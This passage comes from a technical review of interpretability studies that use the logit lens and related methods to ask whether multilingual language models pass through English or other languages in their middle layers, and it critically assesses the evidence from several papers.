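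In Mandarin, 71 per cent of the words went through English in Gemma, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama and 41 per cent in Aya. The averages over all four languages were 68 per cent for Mixtral and 55 per cent for Llama. The Mandarin figures are the least ambiguous because Mandarin shares no spellings with English. The Dutch word for "water" is also "water", so a reading of "water" could be in either language. Fourteen of the Dutch target words are spelled the same in English.

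Nouns and verbs often went through English. Schut and colleagues found that prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did, a claim they make only for Llama and Aya. Pronouns are less clear, since the lens showed the English word "they" in one of the Dutch examples.

This difference between content words and function words is the main new finding from running text. If Llama composed an English sentence and translated it word for word, "the" and "of" should appear in the middle layers along with "lake". Their absence is evidence against the model translating whole sentences, though it could still translate the content words one at a time. The absence fits the concept account well, because "du" depends on French grammar and hardly expresses an idea of its own.

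Missing tokens may contribute to the difference. "Du" and "le" are short and very common, so they are likely to have their own tokens, whereas only 20 of the 64 French target words are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary. Comparing function words with single-token nouns would show how much this matters. Vocabulary explains little of the difference between models, however. Gemma's tokenizer has single tokens for 50 of the 64 Mandarin target words and Mixtral's has them for none, yet the two models' shares of English are almost equal.

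Schut and colleagues suggest that models with more varied training text go through English less, and that model size may also play a role. The four models differ in both respects and in many others, so comparing them can't separate the effect of training text from that of size.

The percentages are not comparable with language probabilities, because a word counts if a good English match appears among the decoded words in any layer, even if the French word was more probable in most layers. Each layer adds another chance for a match, so some matches will be accidental. Scoring each word against the decoded words from an unrelated sentence would estimate how many.

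The Dutch example also shows why readings from running text are hard to interpret. The prompt was "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), and "growing" appeared in the readings several tokens before Llama wrote "kweken", another verb for growing plants. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that the model plans words ahead in English. But "telen" in the prompt already means "grow", so the readings may reflect that word instead.

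Schut and colleagues conclude from these readings and from steering experiments that the models make decisions about meaning in a space centred on English rather than one that is neutral between languages. They think their findings may differ from those of Wendler and colleagues partly because of the tasks, since an open sentence has many possible continuations and a translation prompt has one. The readings alone are about equally consistent with the models using English words and with their using concepts that lean towards English.

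### Newer measurements

Later work has also found that English leads in the middle layers and the target language leads near the end. Wendler and colleagues had already found this order in Mistral-7B. The size of English's lead depends on the model and, to a surprising degree, on the method used to read the hidden state.

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the starting-token count on Llama-2-7B with 16,146 translation prompts and nine target languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish. English was neither the source nor the target, but the correct English word often kept a fairly high probability across the layers. On fill-in-the-blank prompts, the peaks were lower and the probability was spread over more languages than on copying prompts.

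*OpenSeal* (2026), which describes an open model for Southeast Asian languages, tracks the curves during training. It reports Chinese fill-in-the-blank readings for a 7B version trained with parallel text (sentences paired with their translations). Layer 20 favoured English weakly and inconsistently, layer 24 clearly favoured English at every checkpoint, and deeper layers moved towards Chinese. The English phase therefore appears during training as well as in the finished model.

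Qian and Scherrer also found that English appears before the target language in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their evidence comes mainly from altering hidden states, and a logit-lens check on the unaltered states is consistent with it.

The dependence on method is clearest in a second experiment by Bayazit and colleagues, which used 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. They decoded short continuations from the middle layers and used a program to identify the language of each. The plain logit lens gave English much more probability than in the tests with known answers. They then analysed the same hidden states with a geometric method that calculates which language's typical states each one most resembles. In Llama-3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the network, the decoded text still leaned strongly towards English, while the geometric method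 already favoured the language of the question.

The English readings could still be right. The geometric method learns from the states that text in each language produces, so a state from a French question may look French because the input is French, even if the model is about to favour an English word.

Bayazit and colleagues found the same split during the training of OLMo-2-7B, an English-centred model with public checkpoints. On sentences in 21 languages, the geometric method clearly assigned most states to one language from the earliest checkpoint onwards, and it seldom confidently assigned a state to a language other than the sentence's. Such confident assignments to another language were more common with the decoded text, and their rate rose slowly as training continued. The two methods rarely agreed on the language at any point in training.

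## What the curves show in models trained on other mixes of languages

If the English lead in the middle layers comes from English training text, it should shrink in models trained on a different mix of languages. Researchers have tested this on English-dominated models that were trained further on another language (continued pretraining) and on models trained from the start on similar amounts of two or more languages. Developers who change the training text usually change the vocabulary too, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the text.

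### Continued pretraining and balanced training

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, compared Llama-2 with eight other models, two for each of four languages:

| Language | Continued pretraining | Text added | Trained from scratch | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow-13B | 90% Japanese, 10% English | LLM-jp-3-13B | 49% Japanese, 46% English |
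| Chinese | Chinese-LLaMA-2-13B | 100% Chinese | Baichuan2-13B | Mainly English and Chinese, shares unpublished |
| French | Claire-Mistral-7B | 100% French | Lucie-7B | 32% French, 33% English |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic-7B | 75% Arabic, 25% English | Jais-6.7B | 29% Arabic, 59% English |

They call the models trained from scratch balanced, although Jais had twice as much English as Arabic.

The first test used fill-in-the-blank prompts in each model's own language, such as a Japanese description of music with the answer 音楽. At every layer, the researchers scored the whole word instead of its first token. Llama-2 favoured English in its middle layers, as in the earlier experiments. The balanced models mostly favoured their other language from an early layer and gave English little probability. In the models with continued pretraining, the added language appeared early, but most of these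 models still favoured English.

Unlike the other balanced models, Lucie sometimes gave the English word more probability than the French one. Zhong and colleagues attributed this to English answers that are also French words. The Arabic curves were also low, possibly because GPT-4 had translated the word list and the researchers could not check how natural its translations were.

Swallow is the most surprising case. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, the first version of this study, reports that Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and that Swallow added only 100 billion. Swallow's total training data is therefore about 86 per cent English and 4 per cent Japanese, not far from Llama-2's own mix. Yet Swallow's middle layers give Japanese words noticeable probability, while Llama-2's give them almost none. Text used late in training may affect a model much more than its share of the data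 suggests.

The vocabulary is another possible reason. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow 43,176 and LLM-jp-v2.0, the balanced model in the first version, 96,867. The Japanese readings are stronger in the models with larger vocabularies. If many of the extra tokens are Japanese, 音楽 takes fewer tokens to write in those models, which tends to raise its whole-word score. The Japanese curve could then rise without any change in how the model processes Japanese.

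### When the answer is in neither main language

Zhong and colleagues give an example of translation from French into Chinese, neither of which makes up much of the Japanese models' training text. The French word is "préparation", which is 准备 in Chinese. Llama-2's middle layers gave the English fragment "prepar", LLM-jp-3's gave the Japanese word 準備, and Swallow's alternated between the English and the Japanese.

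Zhong and colleagues then ran every combination of English, French, Japanese and Chinese as source and target. In both Japanese models, the Japanese curve rose in the earlier middle layers when the source was Chinese, and in the later ones when the target was Chinese. French had the same effect on the English curve. Swallow used both English and Japanese in nearly all combinations, while LLM-jp-3 relied more on one at a time. In the balanced models, the language closer to the source often peaked first, followed by the one closer to the target and then the target itself. The researchers call this sequence a "Probabilistic Cascade" and also found it in Baichuan2.

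The French models fit this pattern less well. Claire-Mistral gave French little probability in its middle layers whatever the source and target languages, even though all its added text was French. The first version of the study also reports an exception in which Swallow, translating between French and Chinese, gave Japanese more probability when the target was French than when it was Chinese. The researchers suspected that Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, but said this would be hard to verify.

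Zhong and colleagues conclude that these models choose an intermediate language by its similarity to the source and target. Shared spelling could produce much of the same pattern. With whole-word scoring, a layer that raises the probability of 原, the first character of the Chinese 原则, also raises the score of the Japanese 原則. Many English and French words also begin with the same letters. Korean would be a useful target language for testing this because it has a grammar similar to Japanese and many related words, but a different script. A higher Japanese curve on Korean prompts could not come from shared characters.

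*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* also includes a small experiment on the switch from English to Japanese in Swallow. The researchers took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words with the same meaning, each word a single token. They subtracted the hidden states at layer 26, where English usually ranked first, from those at layer 40, the last layer, and averaged the differences. When they added this average to a state from layer 26, the top tokens became Japanese.

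The result suggests that the English reading depends partly on a component that is the same for every word, like the fixed shift in the invented two-layer model. It also fits the idea that the hidden state stores a concept and a language separately. But the paper illustrates the effect with an example and doesn't report how often the vector works on words outside the 30.

### Questions with a different answer in each country

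A latent language might affect the content of an answer as well as its wording. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as its highest mountain or official language. They had each model answer once for the United States and once for Japan, and kept both answers as references. Then they replaced the country's name with "our country" and tracked the probability of the two references through the layers.

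With Japanese prompts, Llama-2 favoured the American answer in most of its middle layers and switched to the Japanese one near the end. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese answer from earlier layers. With English prompts, all three models favoured the American answer, so which answer the Japanese models favour depends on the language of the prompt.

The comparison mixes language with culture, because the two references are an American answer in English and a Japanese answer in Japanese. If a middle layer of Llama-2 already represented Mount Fuji but decoded to English, its output would match neither reference. Adding "Fuji" in Latin letters as a third reference would separate a bias toward English words from a bias toward American facts.

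Two single examples are more convincing. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answered 英語, the Japanese word for English. The answer was in the right language but factually wrong, at least if the country is Japan. Another question, from the first version of the study, asked in which month Japan's school year begins. Llama-2's middle layers favoured September, as in the United States, before the model arrived at April. September appeared in only one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp-v2.0's.

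### Thirteen languages in Aya-23

The Japanese models have two main languages. Trinley and colleagues studied a model with many more, Aya-23-8B. Cohere trained it on a multilingual mix, which the company describes as balanced but has not published, and then tuned it to follow instructions in 23 languages. The researchers compared Aya with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages, about a third of the 156 possible directions.

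The researchers summarised each language's curve as the area under it. A curve that stays at 20 per cent for ten layers has the same area as one that stays at 100 per cent for two, so the area measures the total probability a language receives across the layers but not how that probability is distributed among them. They then tested whether the areas differed between models and between tasks, using a stricter significance threshold because they ran so many tests.

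When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama-3.1 showed mainly English until Chinese replaced it in the last layers. English still had the highest probability in Aya, and Trinley and colleagues say their results only partly support the idea that Aya works in several languages at once. Because English was the source language here, a translation between two other languages would be a better test of whether Aya needs English.

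Across all the tasks, the researchers report a significant difference between Aya and Llama-3.1 in eight of the 13 languages, although they name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. English is not among those seven, so the result is better evidence that Aya makes greater use of other languages than that it relies less on English.

Some of the difference may come from ability. The 13 languages include several that the models do not officially support:

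| Model | Languages in the test without official support |
|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | Estonian, Finnish |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Estonian, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Dutch, Russian, Chinese |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | All except Chinese, with limited support for English |

Llama-3.1 does not support four of the seven named languages. If it translates into Korean less reliably than Aya, its Korean curve will be lower in the last layers, and the total area will be smaller even if the middle layers are alike. Restricting the comparison to prompts that both models answer correctly would remove this problem.

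The same objection applies to the finding that the output language matters more than the input language. Making a language the output significantly changed the areas for 12 of the 13 languages, while making it the input did so for seven. But a model that translates into Korean must give Korean words high probability in its last layers, which the area includes. An area covering only the middle layers would show whether the output language also affects them. The seven languages with an input effect are more interesting, since the model doesn't have to write anything in the input language.

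The formula that Trinley and colleagues give multiplies the unnormalised hidden state by the unembedding matrix. If they did skip normalisation, differences in the length of the hidden states could also make areas differ between models, for reasons unrelated to language.

### New tokens or new text?

In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, Chinese had the highest probability in most layers of the English-to-Chinese task, whereas Llama-2, the model it is based on, has an English phase. The developers of Chinese-LLaMA-2 trained Llama-2 further on a large amount of Chinese text, added about 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary, and then tuned it on millions of Chinese instructions with responses. Any of these changes could have raised the Chinese curve. Trinley and colleagues compared Chinese-LLaMA-2 with Llama-3.1, which differs from it in many other ways, so their results can't show what the adaptation changed.

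The best test would start from Llama-2-7B and train two copies on the same Chinese text, adding the new tokens to only one of them. Comparing the two copies would show the effect of the vocabulary, and comparing the original model with the copy that keeps the old vocabulary would show the effect of the text. The copies should see the same documents rather than the same number of tokens, because the copy with the new tokens would cover more Chinese text in the same number of tokens. Meister and colleagues trained a similar pair for Finnish but did not look at the middle layers.

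A researcher could also test this without training a model, by running the same prompts on Llama-2 and Chinese-LLaMA-2. Llama-2 already had whole tokens for the 139 Chinese words that Wendler and colleagues used, such as 花. If Chinese leads in Chinese-LLaMA-2 even for these words, the extra tokens can't be the direct reason, since these words didn't need them. If Chinese leads only for words that gained a token, the vocabulary is the more likely cause.

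Changing the training text does not always remove the English phase. *OpenSeal* reports this phase in a 7B model trained with parallel text, and it also appears in a second 7B model trained on a multilingual mix.

### Japanese words or shared characters?

When Japanese appears in a Chinese task, the model may really be giving probability to Japanese words, or the reading may only reflect characters that the two languages share. Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, adds another complication because Japanese has kept some of the older forms that simplified Chinese replaced. Four words illustrate the range:

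| Meaning | Simplified Chinese | Japanese | A reading of the Japanese form could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 花 | 花 | Either language |
| Heart | 心脏 | 心臓 | Either language, if the token is 心 |
| Cloud | 云 | 雲 | Japanese or traditional Chinese |
| Knife | 刀子 | ナイフ | Japanese only |

Aya supports both simplified and traditional Chinese, so a token such as 雲 in its middle layers could be the traditional form of the word the prompt asks for, even if the token appears only on the Japanese list.

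Chinese-LLaMA-2 gives some reason to suspect that characters shared by Chinese and Japanese are raising the Japanese curve. In the English-to-Chinese task, its Japanese curve stayed steady in the last layers while its English curve fell. The model seems unlikely to be using Japanese there, because its original training text contained very little Japanese and its developers adapted it only to Chinese.

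The evidence for a second active language is stronger in the Japanese models. LLM-jp-3's middle layers gave 準備 before the model reached 准备, and the two words differ in both characters. 準備 is also written this way in traditional Chinese, but LLM-jp-3 learned mostly from Japanese and English, so the word is much more likely to be Japanese here. The published curves for Aya do not settle whether it has a second active language.

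Sorting the words into groups like those in the table would help show why the Japanese curve rises. If it rises only for words that share a token with the Chinese answer, the shared characters explain the rise. If it also rises for words like "cloud", the cause could still be traditional Chinese. A rise for words written in kana, the Japanese syllabic scripts, or with characters that only Japanese uses, such as the 楽 in 音楽, would show that Japanese itself is active. But there are fewer of these words, and many of the kana words are loans from English, so they would not represent Japanese very well.

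Qian and Scherrer used a similar count for pairs of closely related languages, adding up the probability of characters that only one of the two uses. In the readings they report, the sums for the two languages did not separate until layer 24, about where the probability of the target language's own script began to rise.

### Qwen and models that reason in Japanese

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were trained on large amounts of English and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues found no English output in the middle layers of Qwen1.5, although Mistral-7B showed it clearly on the same kind of task. They report this in one sentence, without a curve, and don't say what the layers decoded into instead. The output could have been Chinese or no recognizable words at all. Qian and Scherrer found that English does appear before the target language in the much newer Qwen3.5-9B. The two models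 differ in generation and training, and the studies used different tasks.

The text used to calculate the Jacobian lens also affects the results. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) calculated the lens's matrices once from 100 English texts and once from 100 Chinese texts, then applied both versions to the same hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B. The two versions gave different top tokens on 51 to 80 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. On 39 of 80 prompts, the most frequent script across the layers was Latin with the English version and Chinese with the Chinese version.

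Random differences between texts do not seem to explain this. In Ministral-3-8B, a second model, lenses fitted on English and Chinese texts disagreed on 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, while lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10 per cent. Using 300 texts instead of 100 made little difference. Trained corrections similar to the tuned lens had the same problem. The plain logit lens is not fitted on texts, so the result does not apply to it directly. But for about half of these Qwen prompts, the language read from a fitted lens depends on the language of the texts used to fit it.

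*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) describes CAT-Thinking, a model deliberately trained to write out its reasoning in Japanese. Jinnai started with Qwen3-Swallow-8B, a version of Qwen-3-8B with continued pretraining in Japanese, and trained it with a reward for reasoning in Japanese. CAT-Thinking did so on every test question, even when the question was in English. The same early training failed when applied directly to Qwen-3-8B. After 15,000 steps, only six of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese, whereas the Swallow version had switched completely within a few hundred steps.

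Jinnai then read out the layers at the first token of the reasoning. Because Japanese and Chinese tokens are so hard to tell apart, the curves only distinguish English from non-English tokens. Qwen-3 turned to English at an earlier layer than the other two models. CAT-Thinking and Qwen3-Swallow had similar curves through most of the network and separated near the end:

| Test questions | Difference in the middle layers | Difference in the last six layers |
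|---|---|---|
| Science, in English | −0.10 | +0.44 |
| Science, in Japanese | −0.05 | +0.57 |
| Mathematics | +0.02 | +0.34 |
| Programming | +0.03 | +0.55 |

The figures are CAT-Thinking's preference for non-English tokens minus that of Qwen3-Swallow, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jinnai interprets the curves as a sign that the change goes deeper than the surface. The small differences in the middle layers suggest instead that the additional training mainly changed the final choice of language. Continued pretraining may already have made the deeper changes, which would also explain why the reward had so little effect without it.

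However, readings at the first token are hard to interpret because CAT-Thinking opens about 85 per cent of its reasoning with a stock sentence in which it asks whether it has permission to solve the problem. It nearly always does this on the science and mathematics questions, so the readings there show the model preparing that sentence rather than working on the problem. The sentence can't explain the whole effect, because it opens only 31 per cent of the reasoning on programming questions and the late difference there is just as large. Readings from the middle of the reasoning would be more informative.

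Jinnai also inspected the decoded tokens for one science question. Many of the tokens from Qwen-3 and Qwen3-Swallow looked Chinese, while those from CAT-Thinking seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers on. This hints that Qwen's middle layers use some Chinese.

### Language directions and token vectors

All these curves come from particular words or scripts. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tests more generally whether the training mix affects how a model's representation of a language relates to its vocabulary. For every layer of six models, Kim and Lee trained a simple classifier to tell from the hidden state whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German. The classifier learns one vector per language, pointing in the direction that best separates that language from the others.

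From the first layer onwards, the classifiers had average accuracies between 86 and 96 per cent across the six models. The language of the input is therefore easy to recover in the same middle layers where the logit lens often decodes English words. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, as expected, because Kim and Lee used the state at the last token. At that point the state contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, and the token may often be just a full stop.

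They then compared the language directions with the token vectors. Each token went to the language whose direction was closest to it. For each language, they took the layer where it attracted the most tokens and calculated what share of those tokens really belonged to it:

| Models | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained mostly on English | 69.1% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
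| Three trained on much Chinese as well | 54.1% | 16.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The figures for the sixth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, were 65 per cent for English and 6 per cent for Chinese. Kim and Lee conclude from the fourfold difference for Chinese that the training text has a lasting effect on the model's geometry.

The vocabulary alone could produce the same figures. If the directions had nothing to do with the tokens, the tokens matched to the Chinese direction would be a random selection. The share of Chinese tokens among them would then equal the share in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary with 16 per cent Chinese tokens would give a figure of about 16 per cent. The three models in the second group all belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Their figures for Chinese were 17.7, 15.7 and 15.9 per cent, although the peaks were at 44, 81 and 52 per cent of the network's depth. The two models in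 the first group, both from the Llama 3.1 family, had 4.1 and 3.7 per cent. A fixed vocabulary share would produce figures like these, which barely change with the layer or the model's later training. Dividing each figure by that share would show how much alignment is left. Kim and Lee leave the effect of the tokenizer to future work.

The low figures for Spanish, French and German partly reflect how the researchers identified a token's language. They relied on Unicode blocks and accented letters, but most tokens in these languages have no accents, so a French token such as "maison" would not count as French.

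Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, analysed hidden states directly, without projecting them onto the vocabulary. They studied two small models trained on broad mixes of languages, mGPT and BLOOM. The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM, whose training text is about 30 per cent English. For each layer, they represented the typical hidden states of nine languages as overlapping clouds of points, one per language, then calculated which cloud each token's state most likely belonged to. If the models translated everything into English, many states from other languages should fall into the English cloud.

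The researchers found little sign of this. The clouds overlapped more in the middle layers, but most states still belonged to the language of the text. The rest were spread over several languages, with a slight excess for Hindi that the researchers could not fully explain. They conclude that the middle layers combine shared and language-specific representations, and that no single language dominates.

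This method can miss a weak English component, though. In Llama-2, a confident logit-lens reading of "flower" can depend on about 1 per cent of the hidden state's squared length. Shani and Basirat kept only the directions that account for 98 per cent of the variation in their hidden states, so the discarded 2 per cent could contain the part that a logit lens would decode. Running both methods on a balanced model that the lens decodes well, such as LLM-jp-3, would show whether they disagree about the same hidden states.

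## Finding where a correct idea fails to become the correct word

Suppose a model translating the Spanish "gata" (a female cat) into Marathi writes a Marathi word that means something else. The logit lens can help locate the error. If the lens decodes a middle layer as "cat", or as the word for a cat in French or Korean, the model represented the right concept but failed to produce the Marathi word. If the lens finds no word for a cat in any language at any layer, the model may not have represented the concept, or it may have represented it in a form that the lens can't decode.

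### The translation barrier study

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, applied this rule to 400 English words: 100 each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They used Google Translate to collect translations and synonyms in 35 other languages. They then prompted Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to translate each word from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into each of 36 languages, for a total of 108 language pairs. The instruction was always in English and asked for a single word. Both models officially support Spanish and Hindi, but neither supports Telugu or ten of the other target languages, including Marathi, Swahili and Catalan.

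The researchers took the top-ranked token from each of the last ten layers. For words of several tokens, they appended the token that the last layer had chosen and read all the layers again. A word counted as correct in the middle if any layer before the last gave an accepted translation in any language except the source language. It counted as correct at the output only if the last layer gave an accepted word in the target language. The share of failures that they attribute to the last step, producing the target language, is

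share = (I − F) / (1 − F)

where I is the proportion of words that were correct in the middle and F the proportion correct at the output. If a model has 85 per cent right in the middle and 40 per cent at the output, 60 per cent of the words fail, and 45 of those 60 points had a correct middle reading. The share is then 75 per cent. For a language that the model can't write at all, F is zero and the share is simply I.

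Averaged over all target languages, the shares were as follows, with the standard deviation across targets in brackets:

| Source language | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% (7.3) | 68.0% (18.3) |
| Hindi | 59.6% (8.4) | 58.2% (15.3) |
| Telugu | 17.5% (4.0) | 52.1% (12.6) |

The last step accounted for more than half of the failures in 65 per cent of the language pairs for Aya and 78 per cent for Llama. Without pairs with Telugu as the source or English as the target, these figures rise to 100 and 90 per cent.

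The target language made a large difference, especially in Llama. Both models wrote German, Italian and Portuguese well, so fewer of their errors in these languages came from the last step. In Tamil and Swahili, accuracy dropped sharply between the middle layers and the output. The highest shares that Bafna and colleagues mention are 82.3 per cent for Spanish to Catalan in Aya and 91.1 per cent for Spanish to Marathi in Llama. The share cannot exceed I, so Llama's middle layers must have matched an accepted word for at least 91.1 per cent of the words in the Marathi test. Correct English words appeared early and stayed until the end, so there was little or no translation left to fail.

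The correct middle readings were often in a language that was not part of the task. When the task was to translate the Spanish "lento" ("slow") into Uzbek, the third-last layer gave the Vietnamese "chậm". English made up 48.5 per cent of the correct readings in Llama's middle layers and 30.7 per cent in Aya's, and most of the others were in languages with plenty of training text. When the output word was correct, it had usually been correct in a language other than the target at some earlier layer too (91.6 per cent of such words in Llama and 92.6 per cent in Aya).

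Aya's middle layers had the right word for 84.6 per cent of the Spanish inputs but only 25.3 per cent of the Telugu ones. The target languages, word lists and lens were the same, so Aya probably does not understand many Telugu words. A low share in the table therefore does not show that the last step works well. For Telugu to Cebuano, Aya's middle layers had no correct word for 74 per cent of the inputs. Aya turned almost none of the remaining words into Cebuano, but these could make up only about a quarter of the failures.

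Accuracy in the middle layers varied with the target language, which it would not do if the model solved the task first and chose the language afterwards. With Spanish inputs, Aya's middle-layer accuracy was 32.9 percentage points higher when the target was English than when it was Amharic. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the target language affects how well a model finds the right idea. Part of the gap may come from how accuracy was measured, because a target word that appears one layer before the output also counts as correct in the middle layers, and Aya has many more chances of such a match in English than in Amharic.

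On four language pairs, Llama-3.1-70B had about the same accuracy in the middle layers as the 8B model but was more accurate at the output. The share of failures at the last step fell but remained high.

### How the word lists affect the result

The rule is much easier to meet in the middle layers than at the output. A middle reading can match a word in any of 35 languages at any of nine layers, while the output has to match a word in one language at one layer. The synonym lists widen the gap, since Bafna and colleagues accepted an average of 7.5 words per concept in English and 12.9 in Russian. The averages for every language except Spanish add up to about 200 words. The output had to match one of an average of 2.3 words in Marathi, 1.7 in Swahili and 1.1 in Nepali.

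This difference can raise the estimate in two ways. A middle layer may match one of the 200 words by accident, which makes a failure to understand the input look like a failure of the last step. A model may also write a correct Nepali word that is missing from the list, which the rule then counts as a translation failure.

The second problem is probably worst for the languages with the highest shares, because Google Translate lists few synonyms for languages with little training text. Two results weakly support this. Aya supports Greek but had low accuracy in it, and the Greek list has only 2.7 words per concept. Catalan, which has the highest share mentioned for Aya, has only 1.4 words per concept. Bafna and colleagues had speakers check samples of the Polish and Turkish lists, with good results, but those lists have about ten words per concept.

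Words with the same spelling in two languages may also cause false matches. For example, "animal" is a word in both Spanish and English, so if a middle layer only repeats the Spanish input, the rule excludes the match with Spanish but accepts the one with English. Hindi has the same problem because it shares words and a script with Marathi and Nepali. Telugu is the only one of the 36 languages written in its script, which may explain a little of its lower share.

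Missing tokens have the opposite effect, causing the rule to understate the share of failures that occur at the last step. Suppose a middle layer represents a Hindi input as the Portuguese "gato", which the vocabulary splits into "g" and "ato". After the first reading, the researchers append the beginning of the model's actual answer, which might be in Marathi. The next reading is then unlikely to give "ato", so the rule misses a word that the middle layer had started correctly. The rule also favours languages with many whole-word tokens, so English may make up less of the middle-layer vocabulary than the figures of 48.5 and 30.7 per cent suggest.

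An invented test of 100 words gives an idea of how far each error could move the result:

| Situation | Correct in the middle | Correct at the output | Share attributed to the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 80 | 30 | 71% |
| The target list lacks 10 correct answers | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 failed words match in the middle by accident | 85 | 30 | 79% |
| The lens misses 15 words that fail at the output | 65 | 30 | 50% |
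| All three errors | 70 | 20 | 63% |

The errors partly cancel out here, but with other numbers the final estimate could just as easily be too high. So large differences, such as the one between Spanish and Telugu in Aya, are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

A few more counts would narrow the range. Comparing the middle readings for "gata" with the word lists for an unrelated concept would show how often matches happen by chance. The researchers could also accept only one word per language, both in the middle and at the output, and discard any match that is identical to the input. A speaker of Nepali or Catalan could judge a sample of the supposedly wrong answers. Repeating the analysis with concepts whose translations are single tokens in several languages would help estimate how many words the lens misses.

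### Right answers in the wrong language

Some errors are easier to diagnose because the right idea is visible in the output. A model that answers a Hindi question correctly in English has solved the problem but used the wrong language. *LinguaMap* distinguishes this kind of error from wrong answers in the right language by scoring accuracy and language separately.

On exam questions written entirely in one language, Qwen-3-32B answered 51.8 per cent correctly and used the right language in 45.2 per cent of its answers. When the instruction was in English and the question in another language, accuracy rose to 60.5 per cent, but only 8.4 per cent of the answers were in the language of the question. It is debatable whether not using the question's language is an error in the second case, because someone who writes the instruction in English may well want an English answer, but it is a clearer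 error when the whole prompt is in one language.

English led among the words decoded from Qwen-3-32B's early and middle layers, whatever the language of the prompt. The target language overtook it only after layer 55, and the hidden states for English prompts and their translations became less similar from about the same layer. When the instructions were in English, the target language did not recover even in the last layers.

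In BLOOM-7.1B, by contrast, the probabilities for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were high in the first ten layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again after layer 20, while English stayed below 10 per cent. But Belrose and colleagues had found that the logit lens often just returns the latest input token in BLOOM. The early readings may therefore repeat text the model has already written and give little information about its next word.

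If the last layers choose the language, training only those layers should correct it. The researchers trained the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B on up to 2,500 business questions with reasoning and answers in the language of the question. They compared this with training all the layers and with training a random selection. The results below are for exam questions on other subjects, with English instructions:

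| Layers trained | Answers in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Training only the last two layers, which hold about 5 per cent of the parameters, is clearly enough to correct the language, but they may not be the only layers where training would work. Training random layers also produced the right language but destroyed the model's ability to answer, which suggests that the training settings did not suit those layers. A better control would train two neighbouring layers from the middle of the network, with settings chosen for them.

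*LinguaMap* also reports that the similarity between languages in the middle layers stayed the same after training, and takes this as evidence that the change did not spread backwards. It could not have spread backwards, because a layer's hidden state depends only on the prompt and the layers up to that point, and the researchers had frozen those layers.

When the prompts included wrong answers in English as distractors, training the last two layers raised the share of reading-comprehension answers in the right language from 42.0 to 97.6 per cent, but the score for the answers themselves rose only from 15.8 to 18.1. Most of the problems with these answers had nothing to do with the choice of language.

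### Facts that change near the output

A model can also have the right fact in its middle layers but output a wrong one. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The middle layers favoured "Ottawa", but the model answered 多伦多 (Toronto). The researchers had 2,619 such facts in 17 languages and focused on those that a model got right in English but wrong in another language, which rules out the possibility that the model never learned the fact.

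For each layer, they recorded the rank of the right answer in English, the right answer in the target language and the wrong answer the model gave. In Llama-2, both forms of the right answer rose from about layer 12, much as they did for questions the model answered correctly. From about layer 28, the wrong answer overtook them.

The last layers seem to replace Ottawa with Toronto, perhaps because Toronto is more common in Chinese text about Canada. "Translation failure" is not a very good description of this error, since Toronto is a different city, not a poor translation of Ottawa. The middle layers may also have favoured both cities to some degree. The plots don't include the English name of the wrong answer, so they can't show whether "Toronto" was already close behind "Ottawa" before the switch to Chinese.

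Wang and colleagues tried to avoid the error by skipping the last layers. They approximated the effect of those layers with a linear map,

h_final ≈ W · hₙ + b

where hₙ is the hidden state after layer 30 in Llama-2-7B or layer 21 in BLOOM-560M. For each language, they calculated W and b from facts that the model had answered correctly, using 25 per type of question. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 per cent in Llama-2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 per cent in BLOOM.

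This is only weak evidence that the last layers damage correct answers when they translate them, because English, which needs no translation, also improved. In Llama-2, English gained 3.7 points and the other languages gained 4.7 on average. Only that extra point could be due to better translation, although Chinese and Japanese gained nearly four points more than English. In BLOOM, English gained 11.4 points and the other languages gained 7.9 on average, so they had no advantage over English.

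The map probably also captures which answers are typical. BLOOM's accuracy on questions about continents rose from 18.7 to 55.7 per cent, by far the largest gain for any type of question, and there are only a few possible answers. The researchers also tuned the strength of the map for each language to maximise accuracy and tested it on all the facts, including those they had used to calculate it, so the gain on new facts may be smaller.

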